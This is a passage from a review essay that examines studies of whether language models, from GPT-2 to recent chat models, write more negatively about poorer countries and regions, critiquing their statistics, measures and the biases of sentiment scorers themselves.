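- Multiplying the two sets of differences in pairs and adding up gives 0.245.
- The correlation is 0.245 / √(5 × 0.0137) = 0.936.

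The same calculation for internet users gives 0.819 if the countries without data rank last, below "low", and 0.898 if they are left out. Rounding in the published means could explain the remaining differences of 0.001. This is a reconstruction from the paper's tables, but two matches this close are unlikely to be a coincidence.

With so few points, neither correlation is statistically significant (the p-values are about 0.06 and 0.09). Significance at the 5% level requires a correlation of at least 0.950 with four points and 0.878 with five. Placing countries without data at the bottom of a ranking by internet users is also arbitrary.

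The country scores also rule out a correlation of 0.935 across individual countries. The four income-group averages span only 0.165, so differences between the groups can contribute at most 0.0068 to the variance of the country scores. The five lowest-scoring countries alone contribute about 0.02. Income group can therefore account for at most about a third of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

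The internet table also contains averages that conflict. France had the highest average of any country, at 0.375, yet the group with the most internet users averaged 0.495. A group's average cannot exceed that of its highest member, so at least one of these figures is wrong or comes from a different calculation. This matters because the study tested every other internet group against the high group and found all of them significantly lower. The study also grouped countries by their number of internet users instead of the share of people online, so populous countries tend to rank high even if most of their people are offline.

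The evidence is stronger that GPT-2 wrote more negatively about low-income countries than about high-income ones. Their averages were 0.089 and 0.254, and a t-test found the difference significant at the 5% level. The researchers probably tested country averages, which is the better method, because treating thousands of stories as independent would have produced a far smaller p-value for a gap of this size. Neither middle-income group differed significantly from the high-income group, and there were large differences between countries at similar levels of income.

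### GPT-2 and the news

GPT-2 might simply have repeated the tone of what people write about these countries. To check this, Venkit and colleagues also used VADER to score 50 English-language articles about or from each country, published up to 2019. They reported results for the five countries with the highest GPT-2 scores and the five with the lowest.

| | GPT-2 stories | News articles |
|---|---|---|
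| Average of the five highest countries | 0.330 | 0.435 |
| Average of the five lowest countries | −0.711 | 0.123 |
| Gap | 1.041 | 0.312 |

News articles about the lowest five countries were still mildly positive on average. Articles about South Sudan averaged 0.169, higher than the 0.102 for articles about the United Kingdom. The gap in GPT-2's output was more than three times the gap in the news articles, and nearly all the extra negativity was in text about the five African countries.

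This comparison probably exaggerates how much GPT-2 added. The researchers chose the ten countries because their GPT-2 scores were extreme, so their scores will look milder on any other measure that only partly agrees with GPT-2's. Comparing all 193 countries, or choosing the ten by their news scores, would have been fairer. The texts also differ in subject, since local articles include sport and business, whereas "The Sudanese people are" is the start of a generalisation about a whole people. The direction of the result is believable, but the factor of three is less certain.

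### GPT-3.5 and the move to the top of the scale

Zhu and colleagues tested the first widely used chat model, GPT-3.5, in May 2023. They asked three questions about the people of 195 countries, in English and Chinese and at four temperatures, for a total of 4,680 texts. The English answers averaged 129 words. They also rescored the GPT-2 stories from the earlier study with the same English-language classifiers they used for GPT-3.5.

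| Model and prompt | Mean sentiment (0 to 1) | Mean hate-speech score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, "The X people are" | 0.778 | 0.112 |
| GPT-3.5, question about stereotypes | 0.819–0.869 | 0.028–0.040 |
| GPT-3.5, strengths and weaknesses | 0.956–0.997 | 0.005–0.011 |
| GPT-3.5, "What do we know about X people?" | 0.996 | 0.003–0.006 |

GPT-3.5 scored better than GPT-2 whichever question it was asked, but the size of the improvement depended on the question. With the neutral question, the distance from a perfect sentiment score fell from 0.222 to 0.004. With the question about stereotypes, it fell only to between 0.131 and 0.181 across the four temperatures. Part of the improvement therefore comes from asking a polite question instead of supplying half a sentence. The study didn't give both models the same prompt, so the effect of the prompt can't be separated from the effect of the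 model.

The regard labels varied even more. At temperature 0, the classifier labelled 78% of the answers about stereotypes as negative and 73% of the answers to the neutral question as positive.

The rescoring also shows how much sentiment scores depend on the scorer. The classifier gave GPT-2's stories an average of 0.778, which is equivalent to 0.556 on a scale from −1 to 1. With VADER, only four countries scored above 0.287 and none above 0.375, so the average across all countries was at most about 0.29. Switching from VADER to the classifier therefore raised the score of the same stories by more than a quarter of a point. Comparing GPT-2's VADER scores with a chat model's classifier scores would overstate the improvement.

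Averages also describe GPT-2's output poorly, because Zhu and colleagues found both very negative and very positive stories among the hundred it wrote for almost every country. Only a few countries, such as Brazil, Equatorial Guinea and São Tomé and Príncipe, had no offensive stories. A GPT-2 user could get a hostile text about France or a warm one about Sudan, though the two were not equally likely. GPT-3.5's answers to the neutral question hardly varied in this way.

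### What people found in the positive texts

Scores this close to the maximum can hide a regional gap, so Zhu and colleagues also had people compare texts directly. Three annotators with master's degrees in linguistics read 2,340 groups of four texts, with the nationality hidden, and chose the friendliest and the most offensive text in each group.

Two choices per group reveal almost the whole order. Suppose that A is the friendliest of four texts and D the most offensive. Then A is friendlier than B, C and D, and both B and C are friendlier than D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown, so each group settles five of the six possible pairs, which gives 11,700 comparisons in all. A statistical model then assigns every text a strength, s, so that these strengths fit the comparisons as well as possible:

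probability that text i is friendlier than text j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A text's score rises more when it wins a comparison against a friendly text than against an offensive one. Agreement between the annotators was good, with a kappa of 0.729 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

In the comparisons, texts about countries with higher income per person, higher scores on the Human Development Index (which combines income, education and life expectancy) and happier populations ranked as significantly friendlier. Texts about African countries tended to rank as more offensive. This order resembles the one in GPT-2's stories. An ordinary sentiment rate would not have shown it, because a Chinese sentiment tool had rated all of the texts positive.

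However, all 780 texts in this test were answers to the Chinese question about stereotypes, which the researchers describe as negatively inclined. The annotators did not compare any English answers or any answers to the neutral question. The result therefore shows that GPT-3.5 could reproduce an international hierarchy when asked for stereotypes in Chinese, but not that the hierarchy was present in ordinary English answers.

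The evidence on the English texts is weak. The researchers had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of answers to the stereotype question in both languages. Its Chinese ranking agreed with the human one, but its English ranking had almost no correlation with its Chinese ranking. The United States, for instance, was ranked favorably in Chinese and unfavorably in English. A model may have learned different stories in each language, or GPT-3.5 may have been an unreliable judge. When the researchers reversed the order of two English texts, the agreement between GPT-3.5's judgments fell from a kappa of 0.748 to 0.549.

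### Gaps in ordinary English answers

*ChatGPT Exhibits Bias Toward Developed Countries Over Developing Ones* (2025) comes closer to everyday use. It asked GPT-3.5, in English, for "any thoughts" in ten sentences about each of the ten countries and territories with the highest Human Development Index and the ten with the lowest, then used a word list to score the sentiment of the answers from −1 to 1. The average was positive for both groups, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.20 for the highest ten and 0.04 to 0.10 for the lowest ten. The statistical model allowed for differences between countries, so the intervals do not treat every sentence as independent evidence.

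The gap of about 0.1 does not contradict the near-perfect scores in the study by Zhu and colleagues. Their classifier estimates the probability that a text is positive, and once that probability is close to its maximum, further praise cannot raise it much. A word-list score can still differ between a friendly text that mentions beaches and one that mentions beaches and a civil war. The questions also differed, with one about a people and the other about a country. Answers about Yemen or South Sudan as countries are likely to mention war and hunger, which lower a word-list score whatever the model writes about the inhabitants. The study also compared only the two extremes, so it provides no evidence about the many countries in between.

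Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, held the facts constant and varied only the country. They removed the country names from 100 charts of national statistics and asked six models to summarise each chart and give an opinion on it. The prompt attributed the same chart to each of 60 countries in turn, 20 from each of three income groups. Two other language models then rated the tone of each answer from 1 to 10. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.97, and one model's ratings correlated at 0.967 with those of people who checked 150 answers.

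One chart showed unemployment falling slightly with some ups and downs. Gemini 1.5 Flash emphasised the fall when the prompt named Australia, but described the fluctuations as "alarming" when the prompt named South Sudan. For each model, the researchers tested all 1,770 pairs of countries and compared the income groups.

| Model | Country pairs with a significant difference | High-income versus low-income countries |
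|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5% | p < 0.001 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28.5% | p < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 28.2% | p < 0.001 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 26.5% | p < 0.001 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.1% | p = 0.72 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.6% | p = 0.49 |

Chance alone would make about 5% of the pairs significant. All six models exceeded that, so the country name affected their tone. Four of them wrote significantly more positively about high-income countries than about low-income ones. The other two had no significant gap between income groups. Gemini 1.5 Flash was one of these two, so a single pair of texts, such as its answers for Australia and South Sudan, is poor evidence of a regional pattern.

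The p-values for income groups overstate the certainty of any claim about rich and poor countries in general, because the test treated the 2,000 ratings in each group as separate observations although they came from only 20 countries. The paper's table also lists a test statistic of about −27 beside the p-value of 0.72 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is an error because a statistic that extreme would give a p-value of practically zero. The design is still one of the best available, because the numbers in the chart are the same for every country.

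### Street scenes and the newest scores

The most recent regional sentiment scores for free text come from *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, published in April 2026. The researchers drew 3,000 scenes, spread across world regions, types of place and kinds of street, from 29,144 Google and Baidu street-view images. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each described every scene in a paragraph of 55 to 75 English words.

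The prompt named no place and told the models to use only visible evidence and not to identify the exact location. These scores therefore reflect what the models wrote about a street they could see, whereas GPT-2's scores reflect its associations with a nationality. A low score in the street descriptions may come from potholes and bare concrete, or from associations with the part of the world that the street resembles.

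Scenes in richer regions generally had higher scores. All six sub-regions in Europe, Northern America, and Australia and New Zealand ranked in the top eleven of twenty, but the order did not simply follow wealth. On a scale from −1 to 1, Western Europe averaged 0.916 and Middle Africa 0.915. The Pacific islands (0.949) ranked second overall, and South-eastern Asia (0.907) was slightly ahead of Southern Europe (0.905). Western Africa (0.798) and the Caribbean (0.772) had the lowest averages.

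The three models' scores differ widely behind these averages. For each sub-region, the study reports the average score and the lowest and highest scores. Subtracting the lowest and highest from three times the average gives the middle model's score.

| Sub-region | Average | Lowest model | Middle model (calculated) | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.916 | 0.835 | 0.943 | 0.970 |
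| Middle Africa | 0.915 | 0.776 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| Northern Africa | 0.837 | 0.564 | 0.972 | 0.975 |
| Central Asia | 0.801 | 0.558 | 0.889 | 0.956 |
| Western Africa | 0.798 | 0.580 | 0.903 | 0.911 |
| Caribbean | 0.772 | 0.508 | 0.838 | 0.970 |

In each of the last four rows, one model scored at least 0.3 below the other two, though we can't tell from the ranges alone whether it was the same model each time. This is clearest for Northern Africa, where one low score pulled the average down to 0.837. The other two models described its streets more positively than any of the three described Western Europe's, so it would be wrong to say that "frontier models describe Northern African streets more negatively". Western Africa's average was 0.118 below Western Europe's, but the middle scores differed by only 0.040.

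Some of the remaining gap comes from the kinds of scene in the sample. After the researchers adjusted for visual type, the score for Western Africa rose from 0.798 to 0.848, for Central Asia from 0.801 to 0.839 and for the Caribbean from 0.772 to 0.803, but the broad regional pattern remained.

### Uniformly positive text

The largest difference in the street-scene study is between models and people. The researchers compared the models' descriptions of 1,000 photographs from Geograph, a volunteer archive covering Britain and Ireland, with what volunteers had written about the same pictures. The volunteers' texts had an average sentiment score of 0.387, while the models' averages ranged from 0.823 to 0.975. Even the smallest difference between a model and the volunteers is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest sub-regions in the worldwide comparison.

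The models' descriptions also resembled one another more than the volunteers' did. In the volunteers' texts, 69% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 34 to 39% in the models'. Asking the models to write from a British perspective brought their descriptions slightly closer in meaning to the volunteers' but did not make them as varied. People who describe a place mention a closed shop or an ugly bypass, and some of them dislike the place. A description that leaves such things out will score well wherever the place is.

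*Narrative Flattening* (2026) attributes a similar narrowing of emotional range in model-written fiction to post-training. This would help explain why the change came with chat models, but the regional studies did not test the same model before and after post-training.

Chat models still write negatively about grim subjects. When *REGARD* asked 19 models in Russian to evaluate post-Soviet people, places and events, their average positivity ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. But two models' answers about the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia scored 0.20 and 0.05. A positive default thus reduces regional gaps mainly when the prompt leaves the subject open, and the tone can differ again once a question or a chart introduces unemployment, disease or disaster.

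Stories with a friendly tone can also differ in content by region. For *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, annotators rated the stereotyped cultural details that appeared in GPT-4o mini's stories for 61 countries. On average, the details were neutral or inoffensive for 42 countries and offensive for the other 19, most of them in Africa and West Asia. In *Insidious by Design*, a small qualitative study of stories by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) likewise found that characters with names suggesting they were Black faced hardship more often than white characters. A sentiment score can miss this kind of difference when a story ends positively.

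### Models without a test

The newest models with published regional sentiment scores for free text are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but those scores are for texts about unnamed streets. The evidence on texts about named countries is older. The newest models it covers are GPT-3.5 for open questions and models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku for charts. No comparable test appears to exist for the several generations of models released since then.

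Recent papers still rely on the old results. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) state that language models use more positive language for richer countries, citing only the GPT-3.5 comparison of twenty places. That comparison supports the statement for that model and those places, but it is weak evidence about the assistants people were using when the paper appeared in November 2026.

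*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on nearly every country, but it measured how often replies mentioned the user's country and did not score their tone. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-nano and two smaller models a user's location in one of 193 countries, followed by a request unrelated to any place. When the location appeared in a profile above the request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16.0% of replies. On average across the three ways the researchers supplied the location, all five models mentioned the country most often when it was in Oceania.

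A direct comparison with GPT-2 would take little work. Researchers could give a current model the prompts for the 193 nationalities and the control, then score the texts with both VADER and the classifier that Zhu and colleagues used. The main difficulty would be the wording of the prompts, because a chat model may respond to "The Libyan people are" by asking for clarification instead of writing a story. Telling the chat model to continue the sentence would solve this, but GPT-2 would need the same wording for a fair comparison.

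## What do themes and emotions reveal that positive-sentiment rates miss?

A positive-sentiment rate counts a story about a school prize and a story about a family that lost its harvest the same way if both end happily. Chat models end most stories happily, so some researchers now measure hardship, particular emotions, local detail, and whether the characters control their own lives. These measures have revealed regional differences that would barely show in a sentiment score. However, people find it much harder to agree on some of these measures, and researchers have not checked others against human judgement.

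### Joy and hardship in the same stories

Bhagat and colleagues generated about 200,000 stories and 100,000 travel recommendations with five models, for towns and villages in 190 countries. A typical prompt asked for a story about a family from a named town. They then used GPT-4 to label whether each story expressed joy, hardship or sadness, and a story could have more than one label.

About 99% of the stories expressed some joy, but 47% of stories set in Sub-Saharan Africa depicted hardship, compared with 20% of stories set in North America. If 99% of the stories set in Sub-Saharan Africa also expressed joy, at least 46% of them contained both joy and hardship. A sentiment classifier could easily label most of these mixed stories positive, and the 27-percentage-point gap in hardship would not appear in the positive-sentiment rates.

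Hardship and sadness were also more common in stories about countries with lower GDP per person. The table gives the correlation between GDP per person and the share of a country's stories with each label.

| Model | Hardship | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −0.50 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.46 | −0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.38 | −0.28 |

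All ten correlations are statistically significant. They are weaker than the 0.935 that Venkit and colleagues reported for GPT-2, but they are better evidence because they compare individual countries, whereas the GPT-2 figure apparently came from four group averages. Squaring the correlations shows that GDP per person accounts for 14 to 29% of the variation in hardship between countries, depending on the model. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same developer.

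The labels are the study's weak point. Bhagat and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often preferred GPT-4's emotion labels to those of human annotators, but they do not report checking any of their own labels by hand. GPT-4 also labelled stories it had written. Bhagat and colleagues do not report hiding the place names, so GPT-4 may have found hardship more readily in a story set in Somalia than in the same story set in Canada.

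"Hardship" is also a broad label, and it describes a circumstance rather than an emotion. It could cover a war, a long working day or a childhood without electricity, and it doesn't distinguish a character who overcomes poverty from one who is defeated by it. Whether it is accurate to portray more hardship in a poorer country is a separate question.

Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two tasks and chose attributes that are easy to count. They recommend qualitative research on whether the texts suit the cultures they describe.

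### No replication with newer models

The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have released several generations since. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the hardship measure across countries, so the result may not hold for current models. The closest later research suggests that the result could also depend heavily on the prompt.

Serious conflict mostly stays in the background of the stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected from gpt-4o-mini in January 2025. They read the 50 Palestinian and 50 Israeli stories closely. The Palestinian stories do include the conflict, and in one, soldiers with raised batons advance on a group of young men. But the villagers typically respond with marches, murals or a festival, and words such as "kill" and "malnutrition" are absent. The war is more distant in the Israeli stories, where the opponent may be a property developer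 or a group of masked vandals.

A low hardship rate is therefore not always a good result, because a model that leaves hunger out of stories about a place at war would do well on this measure, but its readers would learn less about the place. Rettberg and Wigers also ran an emotion classifier, but on 50-word plot summaries because the stories were too long for it. The classifier was trained on tweets and had no neutral category. They used the results mainly to find countries with unusual stories and did not report emotions by region.

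### Local detail

Bhagat and colleagues also measured how distinctive the texts about each place were. Their uniqueness score gives every word a rarity, leaving out very common words such as "the":

rarity of a word = number of responses / number of responses that contain the word

A response's score is the average rarity of its words, and a place's score is the average over its responses. In two published examples, both describing an ordinary day, a text about Marino, a town near Rome, scores 1,296, and a text about Râchaïya el Ouadi in Lebanon scores 24. The Marino text names the main square, the local wine and several dishes, including porchetta. The Râchaïya el Ouadi text mentions Mount Hermon and a citadel, but it describes residents wearing "traditional Lebanese attire" and women doing household chores. Both texts are full of praise, so a sentiment score would hardly distinguish them.

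Travel recommendations for Sub-Saharan Africa were 37 to 43% less unique than those for North America, depending on the model. Uniqueness was less closely linked to wealth in stories, where its correlation with GDP per person ranged from 0.08 to 0.28 and was not significant for Mistral 7B. India consistently had some of the highest uniqueness scores, along with Italy, Japan and the United States, so a country does not have to be rich to get distinctive texts.

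A few rare words can dominate the uniqueness score. Suppose one response in a collection of 10,000 has 200 words, each of which appears in 1,000 responses. Every word has a rarity of 10, so the response scores 10. Replacing one of those words with a word found in no other response, which has a rarity of 10,000, raises the score to about 60. The usual version of this measure, TF-IDF, takes the logarithm of the rarity, so the same change would raise the score by only 1.5%. A misspelt or invented name would raise the score as much as a real one, so a high score does not mean that the details are right.

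For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) recruited 108 people from 71 parts of India to read 540 stories set in places they knew well. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the stories. The readers found misrepresentations in 88% of them, averaging 5.4 per story. These ranged from grammatical errors and clichés to wrong facts and rituals that belong to another community. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people typically had one more misrepresentation than stories set in cities of over a million.

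More detail did not always mean a higher error rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the most cultural items per story, about 87, and had the smallest share of them wrong, at 4.5%. Some errors also made a place sound better than it is. In an earlier stage of the project, a GPT-4 story praised the "agricultural prosperity" of Latur, but a participant pointed out that the district is prone to drought. A sentiment score would count that mistake as positive. *TALES* covers only India and does not measure hardship, so it cannot show whether the gap between Africa and North America has changed.

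### Recurring themes

Two places can also receive equally positive texts about different subjects. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025), raters read 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities by PaLM, a 2022 Google model, and marked the themes in each. A theme counted if at least two of three raters marked it. Eight of the ten cities with the most descriptions marked as cultural were in the Western world, and nine of the ten with the fewest were in Africa and Asia. Descriptions of African cities mentioned the economy more often than descriptions of cities on any other continent.

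The theme of economy includes both growth and poverty, so it has no fixed sentiment. Calling Lagos a commercial centre is a compliment, but a reader who learns only about trade there and only about museums in Paris gets a lopsided view of both cities. Even for African cities, though, raters found culture in slightly more descriptions (21.4%) than the economy (20.0%). The figure for culture is still very low, because one of the five prompts asked about it outright. The raters were all recruited in India, and Qadri and colleagues warn that they may have lacked the knowledge to judge such different places.

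Children's stories have a similar imbalance. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that models emphasise heritage and tradition more in stories for non-Western children than in stories for Western ones. These themes are pleasant, so a sentiment score would rate them as positive.

Sentiment scores describe only the texts a model writes, so they can't detect places it leaves out. When Qadri and colleagues asked applications built on the later PaLM 2 which city to visit for art, history or other interests, none of the 280 answers mentioned a city in Western, Eastern or Central Africa, while nearly half mentioned one in Southern Europe.

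### Valence, arousal and dominance

Psychologists often describe emotional tone with three numbers. *Valence* is how positive or negative a text is, which is roughly what a sentiment score measures. *Arousal* is how emotionally intense it is, and *dominance* is how powerful its subject appears. "The flood was regrettable" and "The flood tore families apart" both have negative valence, but the second has much higher arousal. A text about a government that ordered an evacuation has higher dominance than one about villagers who waited for help.

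In *REGARD* (July 2026), two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, used these measures to score 19 models' evaluations of 500 post-Soviet subjects. All three scales ran from 0 to 1, with arousal going from calm to intense and dominance from powerless to forceful.

The models' average valence stayed between 0.61 and 0.76, but their average arousal ranged from 0.34 for YandexGPT to 0.58 for GLM-4.7. The two answers about the Spitak earthquake were both clearly negative but differed in arousal. YandexGPT wrote that the disaster was a reminder of the importance of earthquake safety, and its answer scored 0.60. Gemma-4-26B wrote about suffering on an immeasurable scale, and its answer scored 0.95.

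YandexGPT gave templated, noncommittal answers 55% of the time, compared with about 1% for GLM-4.7. Across all the models, such generic answers were strongly linked to low emotional intensity. Part of that link may come from the scoring, because the same judge decided which answers were generic and how intense they were. When generic answers were excluded, the most evasive group of models still scored 0.14 lower on arousal than the most expressive group, compared with about 0.17 when all answers were included.

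These results compare models on one region, so they do not show that any model writes more intensely about one region than about another. The study also gives results by country. Russia had by far the highest dominance, which the study attributes to the subjects chosen for Russia, including many powerful people and institutions. A regional comparison would need matching subjects, such as the head of government, the largest university and the latest major flood in each country.

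Such a comparison would be worthwhile because arousal has more room to vary than valence. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on generated stories, reports that these stories tend to have uniformly high valence and lower arousal than human writing. Two regions' stories could therefore be equally positive but differ in intensity. The size of any difference could depend on the prompt, however. In *REGARD*, the differences in arousal between groups of models shrank when the prompt asked for a plain description, and shrank further when it asked the model to describe its attitude in different words.

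### Which emotion goes with which nationality?

Sadness, shame and anger all count as negative, so a sentiment score cannot show whether a model associates different negative emotions with different nationalities. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four models: GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model was told to take on the identity of a person from one of 110 countries and name the main emotion that person would feel at a given event. The 7,665 events came from an older survey in which people from 16 countries described their own emotional experiences.

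The models assigned shame more often to personas from the Asia-Pacific region, embarrassment and regret more often to Western European ones, and frustration and disgust more often to Eastern European ones. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 assigned shame to a Chinese persona, frustration to an Indian one and anxiety to an American one. Its explanation for the Chinese persona cited Confucian values. A sentiment score would count all three answers as negative.

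Outputs for African personas expressed both more fear and more joy. These differences would partly cancel out in an average sentiment score, so the region could look ordinary. Reporting each emotion separately shows both differences.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues then limited the models to the survey's seven emotions and compared their answers with the emotions that people had reported. Depending on the country, the models identified joy in 85 to 98% of the joyful events. They identified shame in 65% of the shameful events for Malawi, but in only 20% for Australia and the United States. A model that named shame for nearly everything a Malawian does would also identify most of the shameful events, so the higher figure does not show that the models understand people in Malawi better. The survey covered only two African countries, Malawi and Zambia, so it can't show whether the pattern of fear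 and joy is realistic for the continent.

The models gave one-word answers while playing a role, which is very different from writing ordinary free text. The study is therefore better evidence of the associations the models have learned than of what a user would read in a story.

### Who has plans?

A story can be hopeful and still give its main character little control over events. McKenna and Tshuma looked for this in 96 stories that four chatbots wrote between September 2025 and February 2026. Each chatbot wrote one story for every combination of twelve names, which suggest different South African communities, and two openings. The character gets out of bed in one opening and collects a school-leaving certificate in the other. The study also includes 16 answers to questions about development, for a total of 112 texts.

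According to McKenna and Tshuma, characters with Black African names usually had to overcome poverty, while characters with Afrikaner names moved easily through institutions already open to them. In a ChatGPT story, Mthokozisi Sithole carries a notebook with a business idea and goals that "sometimes felt impossibly big". In another, Schalk's timetable runs from a family celebration to joining the engineering society at university. Both stories are sympathetic and optimistic, but they differ in what each character can take for granted.

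The two stories seem to have been written from different prompts, which weakens the comparison. Mthokozisi has just straightened his sheets, whereas Schalk is celebrating his exam results, which makes plans for university more likely to come up. McKenna and Tshuma say that the pattern was consistent across the stories, but they do not report how many had it. They also knew each character's name when they read the stories.

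The comparison covers communities in one country, and McKenna and Tshuma describe their findings as suggestive and not definitive. Its main value for regional research is that it raises the question of whether characters' agency differs by region. To test this, someone could take a few hundred stories from each region, hide the names and places, and have readers record whether the main character makes a decision that changes the outcome. A difference between regions would indicate a gap in agency, which neither a sentiment score nor a hardship label would show.

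### How well do people agree?

Finer measures are useful only if different readers reach similar judgments. In *REGARD*, 15 people rated 300 of the models' answers, with three ratings per answer. *REGARD* measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Agreement between people (alpha) | Correlation between the two judges | Correlation between judges and people |
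|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.527 | 0.887 | 0.845 |
| Arousal | 0.284 | 0.461 | 0.565 |
| Dominance | 0.207 | 0.675 | 0.513 |

People agreed only moderately on valence and poorly on arousal and dominance. Averaging several people's ratings reduces the noise. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

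With three ratings per text, this gives 0.77 for valence, 0.54 for arousal and 0.44 for dominance. To reach 0.8, a common target, a study would need about four people per text for valence, ten for arousal and fifteen for dominance.

Noise in the human ratings also limits how well any judge can match them. The highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is about 0.88 for valence, 0.74 for arousal and 0.66 for dominance. The judges' correlation of 0.845 for valence is close to the limit. Their correlations for arousal and dominance are well below the limits for those dimensions, so noise in the ratings does not explain all of the shortfall.

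Disagreement about single texts matters less for regional averages. If ratings are typically off by 0.2 in random directions, the average over 400 texts will typically be off by only 0.01. The two judges in *REGARD* often disagreed about how intense an answer was, yet they ranked the 19 models by average arousal in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93).

Averaging over more texts does not remove errors that always go in the same direction. For one answer about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan, the judges gave an average valence of 0.90 and people gave 0.43. The judges apparently scored diplomatic wording as warmth, while people noticed the ambivalence. For an answer about Tajikistan's 1992 elections, the judges scored dominance at 0.10 and people scored it at 0.80. These are selected failures, so they do not show how common such errors are. But if judges regularly overrate polite texts about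 minorities, a region whose texts mention more minorities will appear to be treated better than it is.

People seem to agree more easily on concrete questions than on scales of intensity or power. In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract character traits, settings and cultural references from about 350,000 children's stories. Two people then checked whether the details extracted from 800 stories were in the text, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.618. Confirming that a character is brave is easier than rating intensity from 0 to 10, so the agreement figures for the two tasks are not directly comparable. The stories cover 27 nationalities, but the published analysis is mostly about gender and social class.

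Labelling hardship is probably more like labelling a concrete detail than rating a scale like arousal, although nobody appears to have measured how well people agree on it. The gap that Bhagat and colleagues found could be real even if GPT-4 mislabelled many stories. If GPT-4 missed 20% of the stories with hardship and wrongly marked 10% of the stories without it, in both regions, the true rates would be about 14% for North America and 53% for Sub-Saharan Africa, a gap of 39 points instead of 27. Errors that are equally common in both regions shrink a gap, so GPT-4 could create one only by making different errors for different regions. Having people label a few hundred stories with the place names hidden would be enough to detect a large bias of that kind.

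## Do sentiment scorers themselves favour some countries?

Some sentiment scorers favour certain countries by a wide margin. One small, widely used English classifier gives the sentence "This film was filmed in France", which expresses no opinion, a 0.89 probability of being positive. With Afghanistan in place of France, the probability is 0.08, according to the description published with the classifier, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*.

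The classifier was trained on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. It has no neutral option, so a single word can decide the result when a sentence contains no opinion. Its 91.3% accuracy on held-out SST-2 sentences does not reveal the problem, because that test does not compare countries.

If a language model wrote this sentence a hundred times about each country, the positive-sentiment rate with a cut-off of 0.5 would be 100% for France and 0% for Afghanistan, and the average scores would differ by 0.81. A researcher could easily report this as a gap in what the model writes, although it wrote the same sentence about both countries.

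Which countries are favoured depends on the tool. Malaya's *Sentiment bias towards countries*, part of the documentation for a Malay-language software library, tests the same Malay sentence with 255 countries, territories and islands. Here France scores 0.04 and Afghanistan 0.17, while Sweden scores 0.001 and neighbouring Norway 0.66. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores 0.99, and Clipperton Island, an uninhabited Pacific atoll, scores 0.94. The nine countries in the UN's Middle Africa region average 0.48, and the nine in Western Europe average 0.12. But the classifier does not favour Africa as a whole, since Niger and Mali score lower than France. Having a neutral label also did not stop the classifier from giving the sentence about Malaysia a 97% probability of being negative.

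Such short sentences are an extreme case, because the country name is almost the only information in them. In a story of several hundred words, the name should usually affect the score less.

### Word lists, classifiers and LLM judges

A word-list scorer adds up the fixed ratings of the words in a text. Venkit and colleagues scored GPT-2's stories with one called *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014). To build it, Hutto and Gilbert had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 to 4. They kept about 7,500 that had a non-zero average and on which the raters did not disagree too much. VADER rates "okay" 0.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Country names generally have no rating, and VADER gives bare prompts such as "The Libyan people are" a score of zero.

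Scorers that use word lists, such as VADER, can misread place names made of ordinary words. VADER rates "good" at 1.9, so a mention of the Cape of Good Hope makes a text about South Africa look more positive. A list that rates "united" as positive would do the same for the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Words with several meanings cause similar errors. Hutto and Gilbert give the example of "catch", which is negative in a sentence about a contract and neutral in one about a fisherman. Words missing from the list count as neutral, so praise in local slang may add nothing to a score.

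Most current classifiers start as language models trained on general text, so a country's name can have associations before sentiment training begins. The labelled examples used in that training can add more. If the film reviews that mention Afghanistan are mostly about grim war films, the classifier may treat the name as a negative sign. Finding these associations requires a test, because a trained classifier has no word list in which to look them up.

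Researchers can tell an LLM judge to ignore a country's reputation when it rates a text. But the judge has also learned associations with countries, and the judges in *REGARD* sometimes wrongly rated diplomatic wording as warm.

### Swapping names in real tweets

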